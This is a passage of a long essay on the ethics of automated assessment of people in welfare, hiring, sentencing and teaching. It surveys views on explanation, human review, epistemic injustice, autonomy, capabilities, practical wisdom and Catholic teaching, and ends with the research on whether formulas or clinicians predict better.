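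Huq replies that officials often act without giving reasons. The US Supreme Court, for instance, does not have to say why it refuses to hear an appeal. He also argues that automated decisions have reasons behind them, in the choices designers made about the data and the target. But those are reasons for building the tool in a certain way. An applicant in Amsterdam could learn from them why Smart Check counted addresses, but not whether her addresses or her assets had put her over the 0.56 threshold, which she would need to know to argue her case.

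Some explanations are easy to produce. An office can rerun the model with one address listed instead of three and tell the applicant whether this would have changed the result, while nobody can run the same test on a caseworker's mind. A paragraph of reasons from a language model is even easier to produce, but a false one could be worse than none if it leads the applicant to spend months fixing the wrong thing.

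The philosopher Seth Lazar defends explanation on democratic grounds. According to MINT Lab's *Legitimacy, Authority, Democracy, Explanation, in Oxford Studies in Political Philosophy*, he argues that knowledge of governing power must be widely available and that people must be able to challenge that power if necessary. His argument would support publishing how a tool works even if no claimant asked about her own score.

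### Hearing the person and letting her contest the result

Catherine Taylor, a woman from Arkansas, lost her chance of federal housing assistance because an automated background check wrongly flagged her. No one discovered the error until one person took the trouble to look into the result. Huq treats this story, which comes from the data scientist Cathy O'Neil, as the most powerful case for a human decision, because Taylor had information that the software lacked and needed someone to hear it.

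He still doubts that an individual right of appeal is the answer. A human reviewer may overturn correct decisions as well as wrong ones, and the people who appeal won't always be those who were wronged. In Psyche's *When a machine does you wrong, what should you do*, he applies this to the 2020 International Baccalaureate, when the organisation behind the exams cancelled them because of the pandemic and estimated grades for 175,000 students. He expects that wealthier families would have been more likely to appeal, which could have made the results less fair.

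Whether appeals add more errors than they correct depends on how accurate the flags are. In the earlier example of 10,000 claimants, the tool flagged 950 honest people and 400 fraudulent ones. Suppose (again with invented figures) that half of each group appeals and that the reviewer clears 80% of the honest people and 20% of the fraudulent ones. She corrects 380 errors and makes 40 new ones. With a much better tool, 900 of 1,000 flags might be correct. At the same rates, the reviewer would correct 40 errors and make 90 new ones.

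At these rates, appeals reduce the number of errors as long as more than a fifth of the flags are wrong. If fraudulent claimants were twice as likely to appeal as honest ones, more than a third would have to be wrong. Huq's objection therefore applies best to accurate tools, and many of the tools that have caused scandals were not accurate. His essay mentions MiDAS, a system Michigan used to detect unemployment fraud. About 85% of the 40,195 claims it flagged without staff involvement were not fraudulent. When staff worked with the system, about 44% of fraud findings were false. Huq points out that this isn't much better than flipping a coin, but it is about half the error rate of the system alone. The staff may have handled different cases, so the comparison is only suggestive.

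Huq also argues against individual appeals on the ground that if a tool keeps missing a relevant fact, the office should add that fact to the tool, which would help everyone. This is sensible, but it would have come too late for Taylor. An office can both hear appeals and improve its tool, and appeals are one way to find out what the tool is missing.

### Believing people about themselves

The philosopher Miranda Fricker coined the term "epistemic injustice" for wrongs that people suffer as knowers. In testimonial injustice, someone's word gets less credit than it deserves because of who she is. In hermeneutical injustice, unfair social conditions leave a person unable to understand or describe what has happened to her. Fricker's example is a victim of sexual harassment in a society that has no term for it.

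*Epistemic Injustice and Data Science Technologies* (Symons and Alvarado, 2022) applies both ideas to automated assessments. Symons and Alvarado argue that a person can be wronged in this way without any material loss, and give an example from the sitcom *Everybody Hates Chris*. A teacher applies for a scholarship on behalf of Chris, a black pupil, because she assumes that he lives with a single parent in a rented home. When he tells her that he has two parents who own their house, she says, "Sure you do." She wrongs him by not believing him, even though she is trying to help.

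Their main case is Glenn Rodriguez, a prisoner in New York whose record was a model of rehabilitation. The parole board denied him parole, citing his score from COMPAS, a commercial tool that predicts reoffending. Rodriguez compared his answers and score with those of other inmates and identified one question that seemed to have too much influence. His supervisor agreed and wrote to request a reassessment, but nothing changed. The company treated the question weights as trade secrets, so Rodriguez couldn't prove that the question counted too much.

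Symons and Alvarado describe Rodriguez's position as hermeneutical injustice because he could not at first understand what had been done to him. The label fits only loosely, since Rodriguez had the concepts he needed but didn't know the weights used to calculate his score. Vredenburgh's right to an explanation might have given him that kind of information. The supervisor is a clearer case of injustice, having known Rodriguez directly and yet counted for less than the score.

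One objection is that nobody wrongs you by believing a better source. Symons and Alvarado discuss a department head who tells her dean that losing a certain art historian would hurt the university, while the dean's analytics software predicts no effect. They accept that if the software were the better judge, the head should defer to it and would suffer no injustice. But the dean has only assumed that the software is better. Such software tends to count citations, which matter little in art history, and it may miss exhibition catalogues.

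People are therefore owed only as much trust as they deserve on the question at hand. Simon Pilbrow deserved a lot of trust about whether he lived in the UK, but he would deserve less about his chance of defaulting on a loan. People also have reasons to lie to a benefits office, so a request for payslips needn't be an insult.

### Huq's case against a right to a human decision

Many people would expect a right to a human decision to satisfy all these claims, and European data protection law contains a version of this right. Huq argues that the right must mean that a person makes or reviews the decision after the software has assessed the individual. A right to human involvement at some stage would be satisfied automatically, because people choose the data and the target for every tool. He limits his analysis to decisions by the state and considers four justifications for the right.

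Huq thinks the evidence on accuracy, the most obvious reason to want a human decision, generally favors software, because software often makes fewer errors than people on tasks that both can do. He also thinks human decisions can distribute errors across groups just as unfairly as software does, and can make more errors overall.

Another justification for a human decision-maker comes from the interests of the person assessed, which include taking part in the decision and giving reasons. Huq doubts that dignity favours a human decision-maker. A claimant could well prefer an impersonal form to explaining her failings to a powerful stranger who may dislike her and spend three minutes on her case. Some people may want a human because they hope for mercy, but Huq replies that nobody has a right to it.

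The third justification is that the state ought to act on reasons and on facts about the individual. Huq rejects it because human officials often act on neither, and because designers can build both into software.

The last justification is about wider effects on society. Automation makes it cheaper for a state to use its powers, leads officials to trust machines too much, and gives more power to already powerful organisations. Human discretion can also let the law develop in ways that its authors did not plan. Huq takes these concerns seriously but thinks scattered individuals exercising a right would do little about them. Regular audits, or measures that break up concentrations of power, would address them more directly.

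Huq does accept limits on automation. He thinks the state shouldn't use a machine where it lacks suitable data or a measurable target, which is one objection to software that rates teachers. He also thinks it shouldn't use one for decisions with an ethical component. Within those limits, he proposes a "right to a well-calibrated machine decision". The tool must have sound training data, meet common industry standards and respect due process, privacy and equality, so the right covers more than statistical calibration. In his Psyche essay, he says that mandatory audits or an ombudsman would enforce this right better than individual lawsuits.

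The limits on Huq's argument restore much of the human role that the argument would remove. Bail decisions, for instance, include the ethical choice of a risk threshold, so his own test would keep a person involved in them. He disagrees with defenders of a human decision mainly about cases like Taylor's. He thinks what matters is whether the system that assessed her was flawed, and that an error in her case doesn't by itself show that anyone wronged her. That is a reasonable test for the system's designer, but Taylor could fairly answer that she needed a home and that a low average error rate wouldn't give her one.

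### Human fallibility and the need for someone to answer

If people are biased and inconsistent, they may have a duty to hand their judgements to something better. Orly Lobel comes close to this view in *Automation Rights* (2024). She finds it puzzling that lawmakers are keenest to require a human where the stakes are highest, given the evidence that automation works in fields such as healthcare and transport. She argues for laws designed to take humans out of the loop. But success in transport is weak evidence about how well automation can judge someone's character, because no later event can prove such a judgement right or wrong.

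In her article, Susienka replies directly to the idea that human fallibility is a reason to outsource judgement. She first addresses the promise of objectivity, arguing that the people who design a system leave their own fallibility in it, and that their distance makes it harder to see. A bank may design a credit model to avoid risky borrowers even if it also turns away many safe ones, and an applicant could mistake that commercial choice for a neutral finding about herself. So software isn't free of human error, although it could still make fewer errors than a loan officer.

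Susienka's more important argument grants that the software is accurate. She holds that even when a high-stakes decision is correct, a person must "bear the moral weight" of it by endorsing the judgement as their own, knowing what it will do to someone's life. Otherwise the person assessed doesn't get what the philosopher Stephen Darwall calls recognition respect, which people deserve simply as moral agents. Susienka thinks this lack of respect is especially serious when a judge or doctor already has duties to a particular defendant or patient. She argues that software can't take on these duties because it is not self-conscious and does not share human vulnerability.

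She also thinks that outsourcing damages the people who do it. Judges who have to apply a harsh law to the person in front of them may start to ask whether the law is right, and officials who only report outputs lose practice in asking. She thinks people should respond to human bias by trying to judge better, and she fears that relying on AI would mean giving up on that effort. She concludes that there should be a right to a human decision in at least some high-stakes cases, which the public should identify through debate. She lists Huq as an advocate of such a right, although his article argues against it.

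Solove and Matsumi (2024), in *AI, Algorithms, and Awful Humans*, also reject the argument that decisions should be automated because humans are flawed. They argue that decisions about people involve emotional and moral considerations that algorithms are not ready to handle and may never be. They add that relying on what can be counted changes the decision. For example, a school that wants to reward good teaching but measures it by test scores will end up rewarding test scores.

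Susienka leaves open how many extra errors recognition is worth. If a judge who felt the weight of every case wrongly jailed ten more people a year than a tool would have, those ten might reasonably prefer the tool. The conflict between recognition and accuracy is smaller when the judge uses the score as an instrument, since she can consider the prediction and still make her own judgement. Susienka doubts this would work in practice, because officials feel pressure to go along with the output. She quotes the legal scholar Karen Yeung's warning that such officials can become "moral crumple zones", who absorb the blame for a system they only partly control. Solove and Matsumi raise the related worry that people often review algorithmic output badly.

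### Human involvement outside the single decision

Jeremias Adams-Prassl, a law professor at Oxford, starts from that worry. In *The Right to a Human Decision* (2026), he reviews the motives for the right, from accurate decisions to individual dignity, and concludes that it has failed on all of them. He proposes that the law should foster human agency by other means, with people involved "before, after, and above the loop". In Oxford Faculty of Law's *The algorithmic boss*, he says that a human in the loop may be a good start but often won't protect people from bias or error. He is looking for alternatives because the UK has repealed its general right.

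In a welfare office, involvement before the loop could mean that benefit recipients help decide what a tool should predict and whether the city should have one at all, as Amsterdam's Participation Council tried to do with Smart Check. Involvement after the loop could mean that recipients have a real chance to contest a result, and involvement above it could mean that an auditor has the power to withdraw the tool. Like Huq's audits, these arrangements give people a claim to a sound system, but they also give people a say in it.

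The failure of the legal right doesn't settle the moral question. The right may have failed because the officials who were supposed to exercise judgement had too little time or information, and an office could give them more of both. And an auditor who checks 10,000 decisions at once can't give any defendant the recognition that Susienka thinks a judge owes him.

### A rejected job applicant

Suppose a woman applies to work at a call centre. Software estimates from her CV that she has a 35% chance of passing the firm's six-month probation. The firm interviews only applicants who score above 50%, so it sends her a standard refusal. The score is correct in that about 35% of applicants with this score would pass. Nobody will find out whether she would have passed, because the firm learns this only about the people it hires.

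A firm that rejects a job applicant because of a statistical score may fail to treat her as an individual if it ignored something relevant that it could easily have asked about. Using a statistical score is not enough by itself to make this so. Suppose she has a two-year gap in her CV because she was caring for her father. A score can be correct for people with unexplained gaps in general but too low for those who were carers.

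The firm most clearly violates her claim to reasons. She doesn't know whether the gap, her typing speed or the layout of her CV counted against her, so she can't improve her next application. How serious this is depends on her alternatives. She can apply elsewhere if this is the only firm that uses the software, but if most call centres in the region use it, she faces something much closer to the institutions Vredenburgh has in mind.

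Without reasons, she also can't make good use of a chance to be heard, because she doesn't know that the gap needs explaining. She won't learn this from an invitation to "contact us with any questions". Nobody has disbelieved her so far. That would change if she explained the gap and the recruiter dismissed her explanation because "the system takes everything into account", without knowing whether it did.

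It is less clear whether anyone is accountable for the refusal. A recruiter's name may be on the email, but *the decision no one authored*, a self-published manuscript, argues from a similar hiring case that a name isn't enough to make someone accountable when nobody did the evaluative work. Susienka's argument is of limited help to the applicant because it is mainly about high-stakes decisions by people who already have duties to the person assessed, and a recruiter who has never met her has few such duties.

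If Huq's view extended to private firms, the woman being assessed would have a claim to a well-calibrated tool, and on the facts so far she may already have one. The limits Huq places on his view still leave room for doubt. Passing probation is measurable, but it partly depends on whether past managers liked their staff, so the tool may have picked up any unfairness those managers showed towards people with caring responsibilities.

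The firm could help her a lot at little cost by telling her which factors lowered her score, giving her a week to correct or explain them before the refusal became final, and having a recruiter read her answer.

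## Accounts of human agency and flourishing

Claims that people are owed reasons, a hearing or a human decision all rest on some idea of what people need to live well. Philosophers and theologians have developed several such ideas, which support different objections to automated assessment. Someone who thinks people should direct their own lives will worry about a teacher whose job depends on a score she can't influence. A follower of Aristotle may worry just as much about her head teacher, who could lose the ability to judge teaching if software always judges it for him.

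### Autonomy and reasonable endorsement

Rubel, Castro and Pham (2020), in *Algorithms, Agency, and Respect for Persons*, describe autonomy as the ability to govern oneself, which includes working out what matters and making important life decisions accordingly. They draw on Kant but add that this ability depends on social conditions, since people can live by their values only if they have suitable opportunities. Deceiving someone disrespects her autonomy because it stops her from deciding for her own reasons. They think that imposing rules she could not accept as fair also disrespects her autonomy.

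They therefore ask whether the people a system assesses could reasonably endorse it. The answer depends on how reliable the system is, whether it penalises people for things they aren't responsible for, and how much is at stake. *What We Informationally Owe Each Other*, a later book chapter, adds a fourth factor, the relative burden the system places on different people.

Their main example is IMPACT, Washington, D.C.'s system for scoring teachers. The city fired roughly the lowest-scoring 2% of teachers in 2010 and the lowest 5% the following year. Much of a teacher's score came from a "value-added" measure, an estimate of how much she personally had improved her pupils' annual test results. Rubel and colleagues cite the American Statistical Association's warning that teachers account for only about 1% to 14% of the variation in test scores, and that rankings based on these measures are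 unstable.

The 1% to 14% range doesn't by itself show how unreliable a teacher's score is, because averaging over a class evens out some of the differences between pupils. In a class of 25, if everything except teaching affected each pupil independently, teaching would account for about 20% of the variation in class averages at the bottom of that range and 80% at the top. But poverty, or a classroom without air conditioning, affects many pupils in a class at once, so its effects don't average out. In the city's poorest ward, 88% of pupils came from low-income families, compared with nearly a quarter in the wealthiest. Even if a system measured pupils' learning perfectly, a teacher could still lose her job because of conditions she had not created.

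Tennessee required value-added scores for every teacher, although about half taught subjects that the tests didn't cover. Those teachers received their school's average score. Teresa Wagner taught physical education and Jennifer Braeuner taught art, and both had excellent ratings from classroom observers. When their schools' averages fell from the best possible score to the worst, Wagner lost her bonus and Braeuner could no longer be considered for tenure.

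Houston's school district aimed to remove 85% of the teachers whom a similar system rated ineffective. The district refused to correct mistakes in an individual teacher's score because rerunning the analysis would cost money and might change every other teacher's score.

Rubel and colleagues apply the same test to Eric Loomis, who pleaded guilty to crimes related to a drive-by shooting in Wisconsin. The judge used his COMPAS score in sentencing him, although the tool's developer had warned against this use. Researchers associated with the developer put the tool's accuracy at about 68%. Its questionnaire asked defendants how old they were when their parents separated and whether a parent or sibling had ever been arrested. Loomis may well have received the same sentence without the score, so it may not have harmed him. Rubel and colleagues think the court still wronged him, because he couldn't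 reasonably endorse such a system when his freedom was at stake. They find it more plausible that he could accept the same tool for choosing a drug treatment programme.

On their account, people also have a claim to information. They distinguish practical agency, the ability to act on one's values, from cognitive agency, the ability to understand one's own situation. An explanation can therefore matter even when the person cannot act on it. For example, a dismissed Houston teacher who learns that the scoring was flawed may not get her job back, but she no longer has to believe she was bad at it.

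Carmen Arroyo lacked both kinds of agency. She wanted her son Mikhail to live with her after an accident left him unable to speak, walk or care for himself. CrimSAFE, a tenant-screening product, flagged him as having a disqualifying criminal record but gave no details of the charge. He had never been convicted of a crime. Her building's manager, who had no details either, still turned Mikhail away, and Arroyo had no specific accusation to dispute.

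Respecting autonomy also requires decision-makers to take responsibility for their decisions. Rubel and colleagues use the term "agency laundering" for distancing oneself from a morally suspect action by attributing it to an algorithm. Houston's officials chose the 85% target, so they couldn't fairly blame the dismissals on the software.

The endorsement test is hard to apply because people have to compare a system with the alternatives. A teacher whose principal rewards flattery might prefer a noisy score, and Rubel and colleagues acknowledge that IMPACT gave little weight to flattery. They also accept that people can endorse some exposure to bad luck, such as losing a job because the local population has shrunk. An ineffective teacher may reject every system that would identify her as ineffective. The word "reasonably" is meant to exclude such objections, but the test then relies on some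 prior idea of which complaints are fair.

### Capabilities

The economist Amartya Sen argued that we should judge how people's lives are going by what they are really able to do and be. Income is a poor guide, because a disabled person may need more money than someone else to live equally well. Sen used "functionings" to mean the things people do and are, such as being well nourished or taking part in public life, and "capabilities" to mean their real opportunities to achieve them. Someone who is fasting may eat as little as someone who is starving, but only the person fasting could choose to eat.

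The philosopher Martha Nussbaum turned this approach into a list of ten central capabilities that a decent society should secure for everyone, at least up to some threshold. One is practical reason, the ability to form an idea of a good life and plan for it. The list also covers living with other people on terms of equal dignity and seeking work on an equal basis.

On this view, the importance of an assessment depends on what it makes possible or impossible for the person assessed. Two honest claimants may each lose a month's benefit because an automated system wrongly flags them both. One lives on her savings, while the other falls behind on her rent and loses her home. These two mistakes count equally in an error rate. By the same standard, an assessment is valuable when it helps people, as when a score identifies families who are missing out on a benefit.

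Alex John London and Hoda Heidari apply the approach to AI in *Beneficent Intelligence* (2023). They write a person's conception of the good life as M(Q, v), where Q stands for the ways of living open to her and v for her values. Unjustified paternalism occurs when someone restricts choices significant enough to affect the life she values, even to help her. This can easily happen when an organisation buys a system to assist people but doesn't understand what they want. London and Heidari add that paternalism often works through coercion or deception, for instance when a system filters the information a person sees.

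Suppose a job centre scores unemployed people on how quickly they are likely to find work, and a trained nurse scores highly for warehouse jobs. If her adviser hides nursing refresher courses from her because they would delay her return to work, he has restricted her choices to serve a goal she may not share. Under this approach, he should find out what she is trying to do before he uses the score. The approach suits this kind of service better than it suits a fraud check, which isn't presented as help for the person assessed.

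Sen and Nussbaum disagreed about whether philosophers should fix a list of capabilities. Sen thought the public should instead discuss which capabilities matter and how much. An open list gives an office little guidance on what its assessment tools must protect, but a fixed list raises the problem of who should write it.

*The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions* (Ji, 2026) raises a different concern, that accounts like London and Heidari's assume people already have a life plan. Ji draws on the philosopher Agnes Callard, who argues that people often work towards something whose value they don't yet fully understand. A university applicant, for example, may discover what she wants only by studying music. Software might estimate her chance of finishing a music degree, but it couldn't measure how well the degree fits plans she hasn't formed yet.

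### Practical wisdom and moral deskilling

Aristotle thought a good life consists of exercising the virtues. That takes practical wisdom, the ability to see what a particular situation calls for. He observed that young people can excel at mathematics but not at practical wisdom, because it comes from experience of particular cases. People develop good judgement and good character through practice, as builders learn by building.

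Aristotle noticed that a general law will sometimes give the wrong result in a case the lawmaker didn't foresee. Correcting the law in such cases takes what he called equity, which he compared to the flexible lead ruler that builders on Lesbos used to measure irregular stones. The person assessed therefore needs a decision-maker skilled enough to recognise an exception.

Exercising judgement is part of living well, so decision-makers lose something when they hand it over to software, even if the software makes no mistakes. The philosopher Shannon Vallor, in a 2015 article on moral deskilling, worries that machines could erode moral skills as they have eroded many craft skills. People who no longer practise a skill may lose it, and newcomers may never learn it. Vallor also thinks technology could improve our moral skills if we designed and used it for that purpose.

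Deskilling would also undermine the use of scores as instruments. A caseworker can correct a tool only if she recognises the decisive facts it lacked. In the earlier example, recognising such facts raised accuracy by 1.5 percentage points, so recognising only half of them would halve that gain. An office that treats scores as verdicts for ten years may find it hard to go back, because few staff will have learned to make the decision themselves.

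This account relies on officials having a real skill to lose. Practice improves judgement only if people find out when they were wrong, and a judge who jails a defendant before trial never learns whether the defendant would have come back to court. Some of what an official calls experience may be prejudice. People also lose little when they forget a skill they no longer need, such as long division. An Aristotelian could reply that judging people is different, because officials still need that skill to decide when to trust the tool.

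The computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum argued against automating such judgements even when machines could make them well. In the 1960s he wrote ELIZA, a program that imitated a psychotherapist, mostly by turning the user's statements into questions. He was disturbed that people confided in it and that some psychiatrists hoped such programs could treat patients. In *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976), he distinguished deciding, which a computer can do by calculation, from choosing, which takes human judgement.

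John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI, asked what judges know that we can't tell a computer. Weizenbaum found the question itself obscene. He conceded that a computer might sometimes reach the correct decision in court, but thought it would do so on a basis no human being should accept. People understand each other partly because they have bodies, were once children and know that they will die, and a computer shares none of this.

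Weizenbaum's argument is convincing for decisions about mercy, where it matters that the person deciding can imagine being punished. It is much weaker for estimating whether a defendant will miss a hearing, because finding that people without a car miss hearings more often does not require the experience of a human childhood.

### The social dignity of judges

Two recent papers disagree about whether human dignity helps to answer such questions. Hanna and Kazim (2021), in *Philosophical foundations for digital ethics and AI Ethics*, base all of digital and AI ethics on the absolute worth of every person, which forbids treating anyone as a mere thing. They ask whether a sceptic could consent to being beheaded merely because of his skin colour or beliefs, and argue that a sceptic who says no is appealing to his own dignity. He might simply want to live, so this proves less than they claim,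 but it does capture what is offensive about condemning someone merely as an instance of a type.

Tamez and Symons, in *Artificial Intelligence and the Dignity of the Judiciary* (2026), reply in effect that intrinsic dignity is of little use for assessing a technology's effects, because no technology can reduce it. They turn instead to social dignity, which comes with a role and can grow or shrink. A judge has it partly because she gives reasons for her decisions and has the learning to do so well. They fear that a judge who relies on opaque scores will become an overseer of machine outputs and that her own reasoning will decline. Their evidence for this decline comes from education, so it doesn't show whether judges' reasoning would also decline, or how fast.

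They also doubt that software can replace advice from colleagues. A judge who consults another judge may face what they call collegial pushback, in which someone she respects presses her to think again, but she can ignore a program without that pressure. They would rather AI systems worked like law clerks, finding information and drafting memos, and they want judges to be able to see the reasons behind any recommendation.

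One worry about risk scores is that they tie judges to retribution as the purpose of sentencing. This seems backwards, at least for scores that predict reoffending. Retribution is based on what the offender did, while a forecast is more relevant to preventing crime or choosing treatment. Such a score can narrow a judge's attention, but probably to the risk of reoffending.

The defendant might also ask why he should care about the judge's status. Tamez and Symons answer that this status supports public trust in the courts, and that giving reasons lets people understand and challenge decisions. But these benefits come mainly from the reasons, which the right to an explanation that Vredenburgh defends already requires.

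They consider the objection that fairer outcomes and fewer prisoners would be worth some loss of judicial dignity. They answer mainly that current tools bring too few benefits to justify the loss, which leaves open what courts should do if the tools improve. They also point out that human involvement lets defendants raise objections.

### Catholic social teaching and the hope of change

Two Vatican departments issued *Antiqua et Nova*, a note on artificial and human intelligence, in January 2025. It says people have worth because God created them in his image, so their worth doesn't depend on their skills or achievements. In this tradition, a good life involves relationships with God and other people, a search for truth, and the responsible use of freedom.

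The note applies this to what it calls social scoring, the use of AI to evaluate people by their behaviour, characteristics or history. Quoting Pope Francis, it objects to equating a unique person with a set of data, and to using someone's past to deny them the chance to change. It also warns against letting algorithms exclude compassion, mercy, forgiveness and "the hope that people are able to change". But it does not object to AI in general, and suggests that organisations could use AI to find people in need.

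The Vatican holds that only people are moral agents, so a decision-maker can't hand over moral responsibility to a machine. It wants humans to bear ultimate responsibility for decisions made with AI, with accountability at every stage, and it warns users not to depend on AI too much. It quotes Pope Francis's remark that machines make technical choices while human beings can decide in their hearts. Weizenbaum draws a similar contrast between calculation and judgement, but he calls calculation "deciding" and judgement "choosing".

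Pope Leo XIV developed the theme in *Magnifica Humanitas*, his first encyclical (a formal letter of papal teaching). He signed it on 15 May 2026, the 135th anniversary of Leo XIII's *Rerum Novarum*, an encyclical on the conditions of workers (Vatican, *Encyclical Letter “Magnifica Humanitas” of Pope Leo XIV*, 2026). In a passage included in Universitas' *Excerpts from Pope Leo XIV's first encyclical, Magnifica Humanitas*, Leo XIV warns that institutions may fully delegate decisions about employment, credit, public services and reputation to automated systems that lack compassion and mercy, and that this could create new forms of exclusion. He also sees a risk that people will be evaluated mainly by the outcomes they produce.

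A bank or employer that followed this teaching could still consult a score, but it would need someone who could look beyond the score and accept responsibility for a refusal. It is less clear what mercy requires of a lender. A kind loan officer might reasonably refuse someone who probably can't repay, because the loan may leave her worse off. Readers who don't share the Church's beliefs need another reason to accept its conclusions about dignity, although many will agree that people can change.

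### Looping effects and an open future

If people can change, they can change because of how others classify them. The philosopher Ian Hacking called this a looping effect. Experts classify people, those people respond, and the experts have to revise the classification. Unlike quarks, patients may care a lot about how they are classified. One of Hacking's examples was multiple personality disorder. As the diagnosis spread, patients reported many more personalities than earlier patients had, and psychiatrists changed their idea of the condition.

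Assessment software could start similar loops. A teacher with a low score might lose confidence and teach worse, or start teaching to the test. Experiments have begun to measure such responses. An institution can also create a loop without the person's knowledge by treating her differently because of the score.

Suppose a lender's tool gives each of 1,000 borrowers a 15% chance of defaulting, so the lender charges them more interest. If 150 of them default, the tool looks perfectly calibrated. But perhaps only 100 would have defaulted at the ordinary rate, in which case acting on the score caused 50 of the defaults. The lender can't discover this by comparing predictions with outcomes. It would have to charge a random sample of these borrowers the ordinary rate and see how many defaulted.

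Feedback loops can also help people. If a college gives extra tutoring to students its software predicts will fail, many may pass. The predictions will then look less accurate because the college used them to help those students.

A prediction based on someone's past makes her future less open when an institution refuses her something because of it, since she may lose both the opportunity and the chance to prove the prediction wrong. The prediction alone doesn't deny her an open future. A 30% risk of reoffending, for example, means she will probably not reoffend. The philosopher Joel Feinberg argued that children have a right to an open future, so parents shouldn't close off important choices before their children are old enough to make them. Adults have already made many of these choices, and an employer can fairly hold some of them against them, though it would be harsh to do so forever.

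How much a person can change their score depends on its inputs. COMPAS uses employment, housing stability and age at first arrest, and a person can change the first two but never the third. An office could give old events less weight or let scores expire. In the UK, the Rehabilitation of Offenders Act 1974 made many convictions "spent" after a set period, after which people no longer have to disclose them to most employers. An old conviction may still have some predictive value, so this rule can make employers' judgments less accurate. But it also shows that a rule can allow for change without relying on an official's mercy.

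Predictions may also shape what people attempt. Ji borrows the philosopher Edna Ullmann-Margalit's distinction between opting, which means knowingly facing a life-changing choice, and drifting into one through small steps. A student who sees a low predicted chance of success may never apply to university. Nobody has refused her, so she has no decision to appeal. Ji thinks research on recourse, the study of what people would have to change to get a better result, often starts too late because someone has already fixed the outcome they are supposed to want.

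Ji's central issue is whether people subject to AI-assisted judgements can understand, question and reshape them. Ji asks institutions to be honest about what prediction can't show, to fit their guidance to people's circumstances, and to repair the damage when an AI-guided path fails. Repair would include keeping records of the assumptions behind a recommendation and offering second chances.

Ji's argument is philosophical and provides no data on how often AI closes off people's futures in this way. The paper is also mostly about advice, with examples such as a security guard in Guangdong who was promised a nonexistent publishing contract by a chatbot. It would be hard to work out how to repair the harm to the student who never applied, since nobody knows what her life would have been if she had. But her college could still invite her to apply the following year.

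### Accurate machines, cruel judges and the state

Each of these accounts has to allow for the good that accurate and consistent decisions do. A family that keeps its benefit because software correctly cleared it can pay the rent and plan for next year. It loses that security if a caseworker wrongly stops the payments, even if she exercises practical wisdom in deciding. The autonomy and capability accounts can easily accommodate this, because Rubel and colleagues make reliability a condition of endorsement and Sen cares about people's real opportunities. Accounts that value the act of judging itself have more difficulty.

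Human judges can also be arbitrary or cruel. Tamez and Symons mention Richard Posner, a former US appeals judge who retired partly because he was unhappy that judges often treated people without lawyers with disdain. Having bodies and childhoods did not prevent those judges from doing so. Software that gave such litigants a fair reading would do more for their dignity than a judge who despised them. A fair comparison has to set real officials against real tools, including tools like Houston's, whose errors the district would not correct.

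Another objection is that the state shouldn't impose one view of the good life. Political liberals such as John Rawls hold that a state should justify its basic rules with reasons that citizens of different faiths and philosophies could accept. On this view, a government can't justify banning automated credit decisions on the grounds that God made people in his image, or requiring human judges on the grounds that Aristotle valued practical wisdom. Nussbaum answers that her list secures opportunities that people are free not to use, just as someone with enough to eat can still fast. Rubel and colleagues likewise describe their account of autonomy as minimal and compatible with a wide range of views, although people who value tradition or obedience above self-direction may find it less neutral.

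A state's assessment tools may already favour one view of the good life, so the state doesn't become neutral by leaving that subject out of the discussion. A job centre that defines success as the fastest return to paid work has decided that a job now matters more than retraining or caring for a parent. It has to acknowledge that choice, though it can defend it to the public.

Some protections are easier to justify to people who disagree about the good life, because people can support the same protection for different reasons. A limit on the use of old convictions appeals to Catholics who believe in forgiveness, to liberals who want people to direct their own lives, and to economists who want former prisoners to find work. If software has proved fairer than judges, requiring a human judge to decide every sentence is harder to justify in this way, because support for the requirement then depends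 more on what people think a judge is for.

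## Statistical comparisons of human judgement and formulas

A researcher can test whether a formula judges people better than a professional does by comparing their predictions for the same cases. For example, a psychiatrist and a points formula each predict which prisoners will break their parole, and the researcher later counts how many predictions from each were correct. Psychologists have made such comparisons for about a century. They call it clinical prediction when a person weighs up the information informally, and mechanical or statistical prediction when a fixed rule combines it. Clinical prediction also includes judgements made outside clinics, such as those of caseworkers and recruiters.

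### From parole records to 136 studies

*Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures* (Grove and Meehl, 1996) traces the method to a 1928 study of 3,000 people paroled in Illinois. The sociologist Ernest Burgess listed 21 factors, such as the type of crime and the number of earlier offences, and counted how many were favourable in each case. Three prison psychiatrists made their own predictions. They were slightly better than the count at predicting who would succeed on parole but much worse at predicting who would fail. They also left many cases undecided, while the count produced a prediction for everyone.

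In 1943 the psychologist Theodore Sarbin compared college counsellors' predictions of first-year grades with those of an equation. The equation used an aptitude test and the student's school grades. The counsellors had both of these, along with further tests, an eight-page form about the student's life and an interview. They did about as well as the equation for female students and significantly worse for male students.

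Meehl reviewed about 20 such studies in a 1954 book. Formulas did at least as well as professionals in all of them, once a later critic had corrected an error in one of the studies. By 1989, when Robyn Dawes, David Faust and Meehl summarised the research in *Science*, there were nearly 100 comparisons and the pattern had hardly changed.

Grove then led a meta-analysis of 136 studies of health and human behaviour. The professionals always had at least as much information as the formula, and usually more. He counted a difference as decisive if it was at least as large as the gap between 50% and 60% correct.

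| Result | Studies | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Formula clearly more accurate | 64 | 47% |
| About equal | 64 | 47% |
| Professional clearly more accurate | 8 | 6% |

The eight studies in which professionals outperformed formulas had nothing obvious in common, and more experienced or better trained professionals did no better against them. The full analysis, published by Grove, Zald and colleagues in 2000 as *Clinical versus mechanical prediction*, found that formulas were about 10% more accurate on average. Depending on the method of analysis, formulas did substantially better in 33% to 47% of studies, and professionals did substantially better in 6% to 16%.

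Grove and Meehl count ties in favour of formulas because formulas usually cost less. The lower cost is a good reason for an office to switch, but it doesn't make decisions more accurate for the people assessed. The results also come from formulas that researchers had tested, so they are weak evidence for a commercial tool that nobody has tested.

### Why simple formulas do well

Formulas usually combine information more accurately than people do, but people may still be needed to collect it. In a 1941 study of electroshock therapy for schizophrenia, a prognosis scale combined 30 ratings taken from patients' histories and psychiatric examinations. Some of the ratings were quite impressionistic, and the researcher had set their weights by judgement. Across all 343 patients, the scale was right about 81% of the time and the psychiatric staff about 45%. The staff also judged how well the therapy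 had worked, which probably made their predictions look more accurate than they were.

Dawes showed in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* that formulas can beat intuition even if someone guesses their weights or makes them all equal.

Much of the advantage of formulas over human judgement comes from consistency. Suppose a caseworker has a sensible policy for rating claimants, but her mood and the order of the files also affect her ratings. If her policy has a correlation of 0.5 with the outcome but accounts for only 64% of the variation in her ratings, and the rest is random, her ratings will have a correlation of 0.5 × √0.64 = 0.4. A formula that applied her policy without the noise would have a correlation of 0.5, even without using any extra information.

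### The broken leg

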